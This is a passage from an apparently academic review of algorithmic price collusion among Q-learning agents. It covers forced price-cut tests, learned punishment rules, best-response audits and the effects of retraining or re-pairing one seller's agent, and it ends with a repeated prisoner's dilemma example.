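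- **A temporary rise.** The partner again lowered its price. Grondin and colleagues had expected it to hold steady, since it would have gained customers at an unchanged price.
- **A temporary rise with the partner's price held fixed.** Afterwards, the agent that had raised its price dropped it below the original level, although its partner had done nothing.
- **A permanent price just above the one-shot Nash price.** The partner lowered its price at first, but not by enough to offset its competitor's lower price, and it lost most of its market share.

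Grondin and colleagues doubt that the agents had a truly collusive strategy, and think they may only have learned to return to their usual price after a simple shock. The response to a price rise partly supports this view, because a seller that raises its price takes no customers from its rivals and so gives them no reason to punish it. However, a crude rule that punishes any unusual price would produce the same response.

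The permanent low price comes closest to what a reformed agent would do. The partner did not follow the price all the way down, which it would have done under grim trigger. Suppose the reformed agent charges 1.51 and the partner ends up at 1.70. By the demand formula, the reformed agent then earns about 0.317 per round, almost as much as the 0.322 it earned when both charged 1.78. The partner earns about 0.204, more than a third less than before, so its owner bears nearly all of the lost profit under these assumptions.

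The partner's weak response also depended on its type. In a later experiment, Grondin and colleagues used a neural network that kept learning from recent rounds. When its competitor switched to a price just above the Nash equilibrium price, this agent lowered its price immediately and kept it low.

### A punishment rule that an algorithm learned

The policies in Calvano and colleagues' market are hard to summarise because each is a list of 225 prices that varies from session to session. In a smaller market, the learned rule can be short enough to state in full. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let people in a laboratory delegate their pricing to a Q-learning agent. Sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. Sellers with equal prices split the customers.

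The agent had learned this policy by playing against other algorithms:

- If both sellers charged 4 in the last round, charge 4.
- If both charged 1, charge 4.
- After any other pair of prices, charge 1.

This is the one-round punishment from the best-response calculation, with different prices. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. Nobody programmed it into the agent, and the researchers froze the agent's strategy before the experiment began.

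Two sellers that both charge 4 earn 120 each per round. A seller that undercuts to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180, but only 30 in the punishment round that follows. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, those two rounds are worth 208.5, compared with 234 for staying at 4. Undercutting pays only if δ is below two-thirds.

Many participants undercut anyway. In one version of the experiment, they had to either hand over all their pricing for a whole game or set every price themselves. This produced 127 markets in which a person faced the algorithm. In 44 of them, the person repeatedly charged 3, then 1 to end the punishment, then 3 again.

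Someone who follows this cycle exactly earns an average of 105 per round instead of 120, and the algorithm's owner earns 15. In practice, owners facing such a cycle earned about 21 per round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. The participants had practised against the algorithm and seen information about its past results, so Normann and colleagues attribute the behavior to a wish to beat the opponent, not to short-sightedness.

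The algorithm's punishment was enough to deter a seller that cared only about its own long-run profit, but not one with another aim. Whether it would deter a retrained agent would also depend on that agent's aim.

### Why a forced cut is not the same as retraining

In a forced-deviation test, the researcher changes one price but leaves both agents' policies as they were, whereas retraining changes a policy. The difference matters because the deviating agent's own policy helps prices recover. After the cut from 1.78, that policy sets a price of about 1.56 and then raises it alongside the rival's. With a different policy in its place, the two agents may never return to their earlier prices. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners, the profit gain initially fell to about 0.20.

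The forced cuts also cover only some of the changes an agent could make in training. By a standard result on single-agent decision problems, a policy is optimal if the agent cannot gain in any state by changing one action and then returning to the policy. Calvano and colleagues' forced cuts all began at the long-run prices, so they did not test this condition in other states. An agent might lose by undercutting from 1.78 and then following its old policy, but gain by undercutting and then charging different prices during the price war. A retrained agent could discover that combination, which the forced cuts did not test.

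The equilibrium check allows for such combinations because it compares the learned policy with the best possible one. By this check, at least one agent could do better in about half of the sessions, usually by very little. But policies that charge very different prices can earn almost the same, as with the one-round punishment rule, so a retrained agent could end up with either a high or a low price.

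## Was the return to high prices caused by punishment?

Prices may recover after a forced cut because the rival punishes the cut and then returns to the high price, so that undercutting is never profitable. They may also recover because the two agents' policies lead back to the same prices from almost any starting prices, whether or not undercutting is profitable. The difference matters to seller A because retraining its agent for profit restores the high price only if no other plan earns more against B's policy.

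Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked the punishment explanation by training 1,024 pairs of agents in the market used by Calvano and colleagues. They trained each pair for two million rounds, then froze both agents' policies and tested them.

### The pattern holds pair by pair

The audit reproduced the original result. After one agent was forced to cut its price for one round, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, by 0.30 on average. In 1,006 pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier level or cycle. The deviator earned 0.035 extra in the first round but lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards. It lost money overall in 946 pairs, or 92%.

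One objection in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) was that Calvano and colleagues had mostly reported averages, which could hide many sessions where the rival never responded to the price cut. These counts address that objection because nearly every pair in the audit showed the pattern.

Another of their objections still stands. den Boer and colleagues show that two policies can produce the same pattern without being in equilibrium. In their example, sellers can charge only the monopoly price or the one-shot Nash price:

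- Seller 1 charges the high price, unless it alone charged the low price last round. In that case it charges the low price again.
- Seller 2 charges the high price, unless seller 1 alone charged the low price last round. In that case it charges the low price.

If a researcher forces seller 1 to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and the high price in the round after. Seller 1 loses money by undercutting as long as its discount factor is above 0.27. Seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts, even though the response to seller 1's own undercut looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Seller 2 could therefore charge the low price in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337.

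A researcher who forced seller 2 to undercut would notice the problem immediately, so the example is mainly a reason to test both sellers and more than one kind of deviation.

### Price rises and a single destination

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for a round. In 960 pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51. Both prices then recovered as before.

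Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from them. This punishment keeps both sellers' profits down, so its purpose can't be to protect collusive profits.

The audit then followed every pair from each of the 225 possible states. In 914 pairs (89%), every state led to the same long-run prices, so such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, whatever caused it. Pairs of randomly filled tables had an average of 3.4 different long-run outcomes, depending on the starting state. When they did return to their earlier prices, they took 14 rounds, compared with five for trained pairs. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso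 argue that the return itself is no evidence of a punishment scheme.

It isn't evidence against one either. Take the one-round punishment rule from the best-response argument, under which both sellers drop to the Nash price after any unexpected pair of prices and then go back up. That rule is an equilibrium, and it passes the same tests:

| Test | One-round punishment rule | Trained pairs in the audit |
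|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts its price after a forced cut | Yes | 1,013 of 1,024 |
| The forced cut loses money | Yes | 946 of 1,024 |
| The rival cuts its price after a forced rise | Yes | 960 of 1,024 |
| All 225 states lead to the same prices | Yes | 914 of 1,024 |
| Neither agent has a more profitable policy | Yes | 1 of 1,024 |

Only the last row separates the trained pairs from a genuine punishment scheme.

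Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, made a similar point in reply to an earlier version of Epivent and Lambin's paper. Grim trigger also punishes price rises, so such a response is compatible with real collusion. But they found it puzzling that agents would learn it by trial and error.

Early training may explain part of the puzzle. With the original exploration schedule, half of an agent's random trials fall in the first 173,000 rounds, when its rival also picks at least half of its prices at random. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, agents cannot learn to collude while they are still exploring, because a rival that prices at random cannot punish anything. They learn only which price earns the most on average, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is about 1.58.

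An agent's table may still hold a price close to 1.58 from early training in states that the pair rarely visits later. These leftover values would fit Calvano and colleagues' finding that agents responded similarly to large and small cuts. However, the agents in the audit lowered their prices to about 1.47 after a cut, so early training is unlikely to account for the whole drop.

### Agents that undercut a real punisher

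An agent that had learned a general rule about punishment should behave differently towards a partner that punishes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their 2,048 agents with a scripted grim-trigger partner, starting with both prices at the cooperative level. Within four rounds, 1,577 agents (77%) had undercut the partner and set off its permanent punishment, and they never went back to cooperating.

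The agents also priced low against other scripted partners. Their price index averaged 0.16 across nine such partners, compared with 0.67 with their training partners. Even against a partner that always charged the monopoly price, the index was only 0.22.

The result shows that the agents' policies do not carry over to a new partner, but it is weaker evidence that they never punished their old one. The agents were frozen, so they could not learn how the new partner behaved. Trained pairs settle on many different prices, so the starting price was probably unfamiliar to most agents. An agent following the one-round punishment rule would fail in the same way, because it would drop to the Nash price from any high starting price other than its own and trigger the permanent punishment.

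The researchers also checked whether one round of memory is enough for a punishment rule. They filled in a table of the same size by hand so that the seller would charge the Nash price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold. This policy punished a five-round undercut for five rounds and then returned to the high price. The learned tables contained no such threshold. In a single round, a seller's most profitable price rises steadily with its rival's price. The learned responses had an average correlation of only 0.18 with that pattern, and for some agents the correlation was strongly negative.

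### The most profitable plan against a frozen partner

The audit's main evidence against deterrence is a calculation of how much each agent could have earned. Write f(s) for the price that B's frozen policy sets after last-round prices s. If A charges p, it earns π(p, f(s)), and the next state is the pair (p, f(s)). The most that A can earn in total from state s is

V(s) = the maximum over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δ × V(p, f(s))]

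Each of the 225 states has one such equation. A computer can start with a guess for every V(s), apply the formula to all of them, and repeat until the values stop changing. A's best response in each state is the price that gives the maximum, and it accounts for how B will react to everything A does later.

The calculation avoids having to check every pair of policies. Den Boer and colleagues could list all 256 pairs in their two-price market, but with 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits, which makes checking them all impossible.

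On average, the best response earned 17.5% more than the agent's learned policy. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. Cutting the price for one round and then returning to the old policy usually lost money, but a plan that also changed the agent's later prices usually made money.

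So if seller A retrained its agent well against such a partner, the agent would usually not return to its old policy. The best-response argument is still valid, but its premise that the convention is an equilibrium is false for almost all of these pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report the profits from these plans but not the prices, so we don't know what prices would follow such retraining. Under the demand formula, each seller earns 0.323 per round when both charge 1.78. If B stayed at 1.78 whatever happened, A could earn at most about 0.355 by undercutting, a gain of 10%. To gain 17.5% over 0.323, A would need B to charge more than 1.78 much of the time. The best plan may therefore steer B into rarely visited states where B's table happens to contain a very high price, and undercut it there.

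Pairs with unequal prices allow larger gains without any steering. If A charges 1.85 and B charges 1.70, A earns 0.252 and could raise its profit by up to 27% by changing only its own price. In either case, retraining A could lower the price A's customers pay without lowering B's price.

### Why the two studies disagree about equilibrium

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Calvano and colleagues, who found equilibrium play in about half of their sessions and an average loss of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer two explanations.

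One is the difference in training. The pairs in the audit trained for a fixed number of rounds, with prices reset to random values every 10,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues used no resets and trained until the policies stopped changing. The audit therefore included five more pairs trained as in the original study. The one-round cut lost money in all five, and the best response gained 10.4% on average. If those five pairs are typical, the training method explains about two-fifths of the 17.5%.

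The other explanation is that the studies measured different things. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the original check covered only the states that a pair of agents reached in normal play. It tested whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then following its learned policy, but not whether it could gain by leaving the usual prices and continuing to depart from that policy.

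The original description is ambiguous. Calvano and colleagues say they compared each learned policy with the best response to the rival's policy, which suggests a full plan. But they also say they found the true values by solving linear equations. The equation for V(s) contains a maximum, so it becomes linear only if something, such as A's own learned policy, fixes A's later prices in advance. The use of linear equations therefore supports the audit's reading.

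The numbers are compatible on that reading. The gain from a full plan equals the discounted sum of the one-step gains and losses along its path. With a discount factor of 0.95, the weights in that sum add to 20, so a total gain of 10.4% requires an average one-step gain of about 0.5%. Across all states, the average loss in Calvano and colleagues' sessions was 1.8%, so a plan that moves away from the usual prices could easily yield 10%.

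If the original check compared full plans, the two results contradict each other, and five pairs are too few to show why. Repeating the exact calculation on several hundred pairs trained by the original rule would settle the question.

If the audit's reading is correct, the loss of 0.2% shows only that seller A has little to gain from changing one price at a time. A may still have a lot to gain from retraining.

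### Retraining one agent against a colluding partner

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tested this kind of retraining in a smaller market with five possible prices. After two agents had settled on high prices, Courthoud restarted exploration for one and froze the other. Over 100 simulations, the retrained agent found a more profitable policy. When the frozen partner always charged the one-shot Nash price, the retrained agent kept charging the competitive price and gained nothing.

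Courthoud therefore suggests retraining as a test for collusion. If an agent learns a more profitable strategy when retrained alone, it was probably colluding before. But the test would miss the collusion that is hardest to undo, where the high price is a true equilibrium. The agent would then find nothing more profitable, just as it finds nothing more profitable against a competitive rival.

Courthoud acknowledges that retraining in a live market is also impractical, because it is expensive for the firm and all the other agents would have to stop learning in the meantime. An alternative version of the test retrains the agent on its own recorded data, using the latest observation for each combination of state and price. Agents retrained this way consistently chose more competitive prices, but in the market where they could see their rival's prices, their profits were not significantly higher.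 This is the closest available evidence on where prices go after retraining, but it covers only the retrained agent's own price.

Another of Courthoud's experiments shows how a one-round price cut can lose money even if nobody retaliates. Each agent could see only its own last price, yet average prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. After a forced cut, the rival kept its price unchanged because it could not see the cut. The agent that had cut its price lowered it even further in the next round before raising it again, which cost it more than the first cut had earned.

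Courthoud calls this self-punishment. The whole loss comes from the agent's own policy, so a retrained agent can avoid it by choosing a better price after the cut. When Courthoud retrained one of these agents, its profits rose.

### Prices that stay high because exploration has ended

Agents miss such opportunities because they hardly ever try two unusual prices in a row late in training. With the original exploration schedule, the chance of exploring in two given consecutive rounds is about 1 in 3,000 after a million rounds, and about 1 in 160,000 after one and a half million. An agent can still learn what happens if it undercuts once and then follows its old policy, but it gets almost no chance to learn what happens if it undercuts and then does something else.

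Courthoud therefore considers it crucial that both agents learn at the same time. If one agent explored heavily after the other had settled on a strategy, the exploring agent would learn to exploit its partner. *Artificial Collusion*, as published in *Management Science* in June 2026, also stresses that both firms must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. The paper suggests that such close synchronisation would require an explicit cartel agreement.

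Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the result as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's expectations are correct for everything that happens but may be wrong about everything else. In their account, prices stay high because, once exploration has faded, no agent tries the deviations that would be profitable.

To test this explanation, they gave the agents more prices to choose from without giving them more training. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This fits their explanation, since the same amount of exploration had to cover far more states. But agents with too little experience would also be worse at learning to punish, so the result doesn't rule out the punishment explanation.

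*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that prices can lock in when Q-learning agents explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest learned value. Suppose every entry in both agents' Q-tables starts at zero, and both happen to charge 1.78 throughout exploration. Each then has a positive value for 1.78 and zero for every other price. Once exploration ends, both will charge 1.78 forever because neither has ever observed what undercutting earns.

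The proof gives a lower bound on the probability of this outcome, but the bound rests on a single, very unlikely sequence of choices. With 15 prices, two agents choosing at random have only a 1 in 225 chance of both picking a given price in any round. The argument also applies to the competitive price. The proof therefore shows that lock-in is possible without punishment, but it doesn't explain why trained agents usually end up with high prices. Calvano and colleagues' agents explored long enough to have tried undercutting.

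Banchio and Mantegazza propose a mechanism, summarised by Calvano and colleagues in their 2023 paper, that favours high prices without punishment. The agents cannot punish because they have no memory. They choose between cooperating and defecting, and each agent updates only the value of the action it has just taken.

A simplified example with the profits from the two-price market shows how their errors can become linked. Suppose both agents care only about current profit, and both value the low price at 0.31 and the high price at 0.30. Both charge the low price and earn 0.223. With a learning rate of 0.15, each agent's value for the low price falls to 0.297, so both switch to the high price together. They then earn 0.337, which raises their value for the high price. Neither has seen the 0.368 that it would earn by charging the low price while the other charges the high one. When one of them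 eventually discovers this through exploration, both may return to the low price for a while, until their values for it fall and they switch together again.

This coupling depends on limited exploration. According to Calvano and colleagues, agents that explore more, or start with neutral values, learn to defect. The agents without memory in the original experiment started with neutral values and explored extensively, and they priced almost competitively. Coupling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the much higher prices among agents with memory, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that something similar may keep those pairs' prices high.

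### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper to separate these explanations. They call collusion genuine if agents keep prices high because undercutting would bring costly retaliation. They call it spurious if undercutting would earn the agents more but they fail to do it.

Their experiment used two sellers with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. They compared two ways of exploring. Some agents tried prices at random, as in the original study. Others started with profit estimates that were far too high for every price. Each price these agents tried earned less than estimated, so they kept switching prices until their estimates matched what they actually earned.

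Among agents without memory, those that explored at random almost always settled on the lowest price above cost, about 1.07. Those with inflated starting values settled on much higher prices, even though they had no way to punish. With one round of memory, inflated values again led to high prices, even when the discount factor (the weight agents give to future profit) was close to zero. Random explorers charged competitive prices when the discount factor was low, and earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when it was high enough. Forced price cuts led to punishment among random explorers with a high discount factor, but not among agents with inflated starting values.

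These results are a serious problem for the idea that prices stay high only because nobody tries to undercut. If that were the whole explanation, the discount factor should matter little. The audit did not test the effect of the discount factor, because all its agents had the same one, 0.95.

But the results do not show that the rival causes the expected losses. A self-punishing agent would also lose future profit after a price cut, and would also undercut if it cared only about the present. The 2023 paper does not report how much an agent could earn by following the best full plan against its partner.

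The two accounts can therefore both be partly right. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may discourage simple price cuts, but they call the deterrence incomplete. In the 2023 paper's terms, the collusion is genuine when tested against a one-round cut but spurious when tested against the best available plan.

Agents reach genuine collusion more often in simpler markets. Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with two prices, where each policy covers only four states. In 41% of the simulations, both agents learned win-stay, lose-shift, the one-round punishment strategy, and were in equilibrium. Another 2.4% ended with both playing grim trigger, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The remaining 53% were not in equilibrium. Since both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, at least two-fifths of that high pricing did not come from a punishment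 equilibrium.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that Q-learning agents in a simplified market learn to punish price deviations, and that the most successful ones use a win-stay, lose-shift strategy. A patient agent retrained for profit against a frozen partner using that strategy would return to the high price.

Better learning methods may have the same effect as simpler markets. The algorithms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* use information about how prices and policies are related, which Q-learning ignores. In some runs they reached collusive prices at which each agent's policy was a best response to the other's, and did so much faster than Q-learning. If commercial pricing software improves in this way, retraining one agent may become less effective, because the other agent's policy will contain fewer mistakes to exploit.

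## What happens when an agent gets a new partner and learning continues?

Replacing an agent can fail even after it seems to have worked. For example, seller A installs a new agent, the old convention breaks down, and prices fall. But if both sellers' agents keep learning, they may settle into a new convention with high prices.

### Two trained strangers

Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-pairing agents. They took agents from pairs that had converged and gave each one a partner from another pair. The agents no longer tried prices at random, but they still updated their tables after every round.

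The average profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. At first, the agents kept choosing prices that had been profitable with their old partners but no longer were. The profit gain then rose again, and the agents settled in less than a tenth of the time their original training had taken. The profit gain ended somewhat below its original level, but reached it again when the researchers switched random exploration back on.

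A tenth of the original training is still about 150,000 rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, high prices return after roughly 40,000 rounds. The paper equates 10,000 rounds with about three months, based on Amazon sellers updating prices every 15 minutes. At that pace, 40,000 rounds would take more than a year and 150,000 more than four years, and buyers would pay less in the meantime.

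### The same test with frozen policies

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, paired agents with new partners, both with learning off and with learning on, in a similar market with 20 prices and eight cost levels. With their training partners, the agents had an average profit gain of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs.

Frozen agents with new partners charged close to the one-shot Nash price on average. Giving them more time made no difference, because two agents that no longer learn soon settle into a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. When the agents could keep learning without random exploration, profits exceeded the Nash level within the first 1,000 rounds and eventually recovered most of the loss. After relearning, each seller's average profit gain was between 0.65 and 0.88 across the combinations of costs.

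Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on a larger scale, with 2,000 random matchings, each followed from all 225 possible states. The price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the Nash level in 7.4% of matchings. If both sellers charge the same price, an index of 0.134 corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.22. The initial collapse is therefore about as large as the one Calvano and colleagues found when agents kept learning, but frozen agents never recover.

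### Overfitting to a partner

A learned rule overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A pricing agent's training examples include its partner's reactions, and most of the 225 states rarely come up late in training.

Suppose A's agent and its old partner recovered from a disturbance by both charging 1.51, then 1.58, then 1.70, then 1.78. With a new partner, A's agent still charges 1.58 after a round at 1.51, but the partner might charge 1.55. That combination never came up in the old recovery, so A's table may contain almost any price for the next round, and the pair may never get back to 1.78.

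Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the index fell just as far, to 0.138, when they matched agents whose old pairs had settled on the same price. Two frozen agents that both charge 1.78 after a round at 1.78 would stay there forever if they started there, but they lack a shared way to return to it from other prices. If seller A installed an agent that had learned the same price elsewhere, and both sellers were charging that price on the day of the switch, nothing would change until something disturbed the market.

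It is less clear how much of the collapse comes from overfitting to one particular partner. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, matched frozen Q-learning agents with agents they had never trained with. Those that had trained with a single partner lost 0.28 in profit gain, and those that had rotated among three partners lost 0.18. The confidence interval for the 0.10 difference includes zero. Most of the loss may therefore come from meeting any unfamiliar partner, and training with several partners may not remove it.

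### Agents that see only their own price

Eschenbaum and colleagues reduced the scope for overfitting by letting each agent see only its own last price, which cut the table from 400 states to 20. In markets with higher costs, the agents still reached high profits in training and earned almost the same profits with a new partner.

This follows almost automatically from the design, because a frozen agent that cannot see its partner's prices charges the same sequence of prices whoever the partner is. Arslan and colleagues found the same contrast when they swapped the partners of frozen agents. The profit gain fell by 0.33 when the agents could see each other's prices, but by only 0.02 when they could not.

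However, Courthoud's agents, which also could not see rivals' prices, could not punish a price cut, and one of them earned more after retraining. Hiding rivals' prices therefore protects high prices against a change of partner, but not against a partner that is looking for a better reply. In line with this, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that agents with this restriction earned less with new partners when they kept learning than when they were frozen.

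### How learning rebuilds high prices

High prices came back even though the agents had stopped exploring at random. The update rule suggests that this happens because the estimates in a trained agent's table are too high. The agent learned them when both sellers charged high prices. When it earns less with the new partner than it estimated, it lowers its estimate for the price it is using until another price looks better.

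If both prices stay constant, each round changes the agent's estimate Q for its current price by

α × [π − (1 − δ) × Q] = 0.15 × (π − 0.05 × Q)

An estimate of 6.30 is therefore stable only if the agent earns 0.05 × 6.30 = 0.315 per round. Suppose both agents start with estimates of 6.30 for the prices they are using.

1. **Low prices disappoint.** If both charge the Nash price, each earns 0.223, and each estimate falls by about 0.014 per round.
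2. **The agents switch.** If the next-best price in the same row stands at 6.20, it overtakes the current price after about eight rounds. The agent then tries it, although random exploration is off.
3. **The search goes on.** Any combination that pays one of the agents less than its table predicts eventually makes that agent change its price.
4. **High prices hold.** If both agents reach 1.78, each earns 0.322. That is more than 0.315, so their estimates rise and both stay.

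The Nash price can last only after the relevant estimates have fallen to about 4.46 (0.223 ÷ 0.05), unless every other price in the row looks even worse. But each failed combination lowers the agents' estimates, so they will accept a lower profit later. This may be why the re-paired agents ended below their original level.

This explanation is an inference from the update rule, but several results support it. Untrained agents with inflated starting estimates also reach high prices. In the original market of Calvano and colleagues, such agents colluded almost perfectly without random exploration. Chica and colleagues describe a proof that an agent playing against a copy of itself can learn win-stay, lose-shift instead of permanent defection, under conditions that include optimistic starting values.

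*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* varied trained agents' optimism directly by rescaling their tables without changing which price each agent preferred in each state. The agents then learned against opponents they had not trained with. For a group that had colluded in training and now learned quickly, the profit gain averaged 0.41 across ten kinds of opponent when all agents' highest estimates matched permanent monopoly profits. The average fell to 0.34 when those estimates were halfway between the monopoly and competitive levels, and to 0.27 when they were at the competitive level, even though the last case included extra random exploration.

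None of these steps requires an agent to punish its partner, so an agent may be able to earn more by switching to a policy that departs from the rebuilt convention. This was true of the original conventions for almost all the pairs in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Calvano and colleagues do not report testing whether their re-paired agents reached an equilibrium.

### Learning speed and exploration

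Faster learning brings high prices back sooner. In the same experiments, trained agents that had not learned together played each other at three learning rates. The figures below are for agents that had colluded in training but were vulnerable to an opponent that played the best response to them. Competitive profit is 0.22 and monopoly profit is 0.34.

| Learning rate of both agents | Average profit in games of 3,000 rounds | Average profit in games of 10,000 rounds |
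|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

By the end of the longer games, the fastest learners had a profit gain of about 0.70. Those games span roughly three months of Amazon price updates, while the recovery that Calvano and colleagues observed at a learning rate of 0.15 would take more than a year. An owner who expects the market to need years to recover may be wrong if its rivals' software learns quickly.

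More advanced algorithms can also reach high prices sooner from scratch. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, profits first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed, all within about 50,000 rounds. But the average profit gain was about 0.30, which is lower than if both agents had chosen prices at random.

Random exploration can help agents rebuild a convention or prevent them from doing so. It helped the re-paired agents regain their original profits, but exploration is likely to do this only if it is temporary. According to Bichler and colleagues, Q-learning agents that keep exploring enough do not collude. If A's owner restarted exploration so often that it never faded, the agents might not rebuild a convention.

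Cost differences between the sellers also affect the outcome. Eschenbaum and colleagues saw profits recover when costs differed, but they adjusted product quality so that a lower cost gave no advantage. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* left quality unchanged, so the lower-cost seller had an advantage. When each owner also chose the policy and learning rate that served it best, collusion largely disappeared. The lower-cost seller did better by starting from a competitive policy.

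### Partners that keep changing

After a single replacement, the agents have as long as they need to settle again. Calvano and colleagues tested a less stable market, in which one seller repeatedly entered and left while one or two others stayed permanently. The changing seller had a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of entering or leaving each round, so each stay lasted 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average.

In this variant, rivals barely responded to a price cut, yet the profit gain was still nearly 0.6. In fewer than 10% of sessions, the agents were playing best responses at the prices they reached.

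Entry and exit differ from replacement. The same seller left and returned, and this disruption was part of training from the start. The agents could also see when that seller was absent, so they could learn one response for when it was there and another for when it wasn't. A replacement agent, by contrast, arrives without warning and has a policy the others have never encountered.

Arslan and colleagues tested more frequent partner changes. Their agents set prices with a Q-learning table attached to a small language model. Some agents kept one partner throughout training, while others changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain by 0.27 and the price index by 0.17 compared with changing partners.

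When agents could see their rivals' prices, much of this gap reflected how quickly prices rose. By the end of training, the gap was 0.15 and no longer clearly different from zero. When rivals' prices were hidden, the gap had grown to 0.52, although agents could not see price cuts and so could not punish them.

Arslan and colleagues suggest that the coupling proposed by Banchio and Mantegazza is involved. Agents with changing partners share less history, so their estimates are less likely to rise together.

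The evidence for this explanation is mixed. As it implies, changing partners made no difference in a market with only two agents, where each always meets the same partner. But only about half of the predictions the researchers recorded in advance came out in the expected direction. A competing explanation is that an agent with several partners learns a reply to their average behavior, which is more competitive.

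Constant rotation therefore differs from a single replacement because it gives each pair little time to rebuild a convention. A platform that assigns trading partners could rotate them, but Seller A cannot do this by retraining its own agent. Rotation also isn't an option for two petrol stations on the same road, because they will always compete with each other.

### The missing experiment

The re-pairing tests match two agents that have each trained with another partner. But in Seller A's case, only A's agent starts again, while B's agent continues as before. No published experiment appears to reset or retrain one agent, let its old partner keep learning, and follow the pair until their behavior settles. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* lists rematching as a question for future research.

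The closest evidence comes from *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, which matched agents with randomly filled tables against trained agents that kept learning. In games of 10,000 rounds against partners that had colluded in training, the new agents averaged 0.25 to 0.27 per round and their partners averaged 0.29 to 0.31. Together, these earnings amount to a profit gain of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. In games of 3,000 rounds, the new agents averaged only 0.23 to 0.25, so their profits were probably still rising.

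Market profits therefore stayed well above the competitive level after one side started again, though the new agent's owner bore more of the lost profit. The partner's learning rate made little difference to the new agent, which earned only about 0.01 less against a trained agent that barely adapted than against a fast learner. The partner's algorithm may matter more. New Q-learning agents did well against most agents trained with UCB, a method that favours actions it has rarely tried, because those agents' policies were easier to exploit.

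These games differ from a reset in a live market. They began at random prices instead of the old collusive price, the researchers had rescaled the trained agents' estimates, and play ended long before Q-learning usually settles. The reported profits also do not show what each seller charged.

A direct test would train many pairs in the usual way, save both tables, and continue each pair from its current prices under several conditions:

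- Neither agent changes.
- A's agent keeps its table but starts exploring again, while B's agent keeps learning.
- A's agent starts with an untrained table, while B's agent keeps learning.
- A's agent starts with an untrained table, while B's policy is frozen.
- A trained stranger takes A's place, as in the re-pairing experiment by Calvano and colleagues.

Researchers would follow the pairs for at least two million rounds and record each seller's price separately, because A could undercut while B stayed at the old price. Once the prices settled, they would calculate each agent's best response to see whether the new convention was an equilibrium.

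A's exploration could cost its owner profit without hurting B much. Suppose A tries 1.70, the middle of the price range, while B charges 1.58, roughly the best reply to a rival that prices at random. A earns 0.24, but B earns 0.32, as much as in the old convention. B's estimates could therefore stay high while A explores, which might help high prices return later. To test this, researchers could add a condition that scales B's estimates down to the competitive level before A's agent starts again. If B's high estimates drive the recovery, prices should stay low for longer in that condition.

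## Why does a lone cooperator lose when everyone else defects?

Unlike in a price cartel, every owner in a mutually harmful convention would earn more if all the agents changed together. But an agent that reforms alone usually earns less than before, even though nobody punishes it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

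Suppose that after each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. This probability affects expected payoffs in the same way as a discount factor of 0.9. Two permanent defectors each earn 1 per round, so each has an expected total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Now one owner retrains its agent to play tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this strategy famous with his computer tournaments. As Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, recall, it won on total score without outscoring any opponent. These are the expected totals:

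| Player | Partner | Player's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | 9 | 14 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 |

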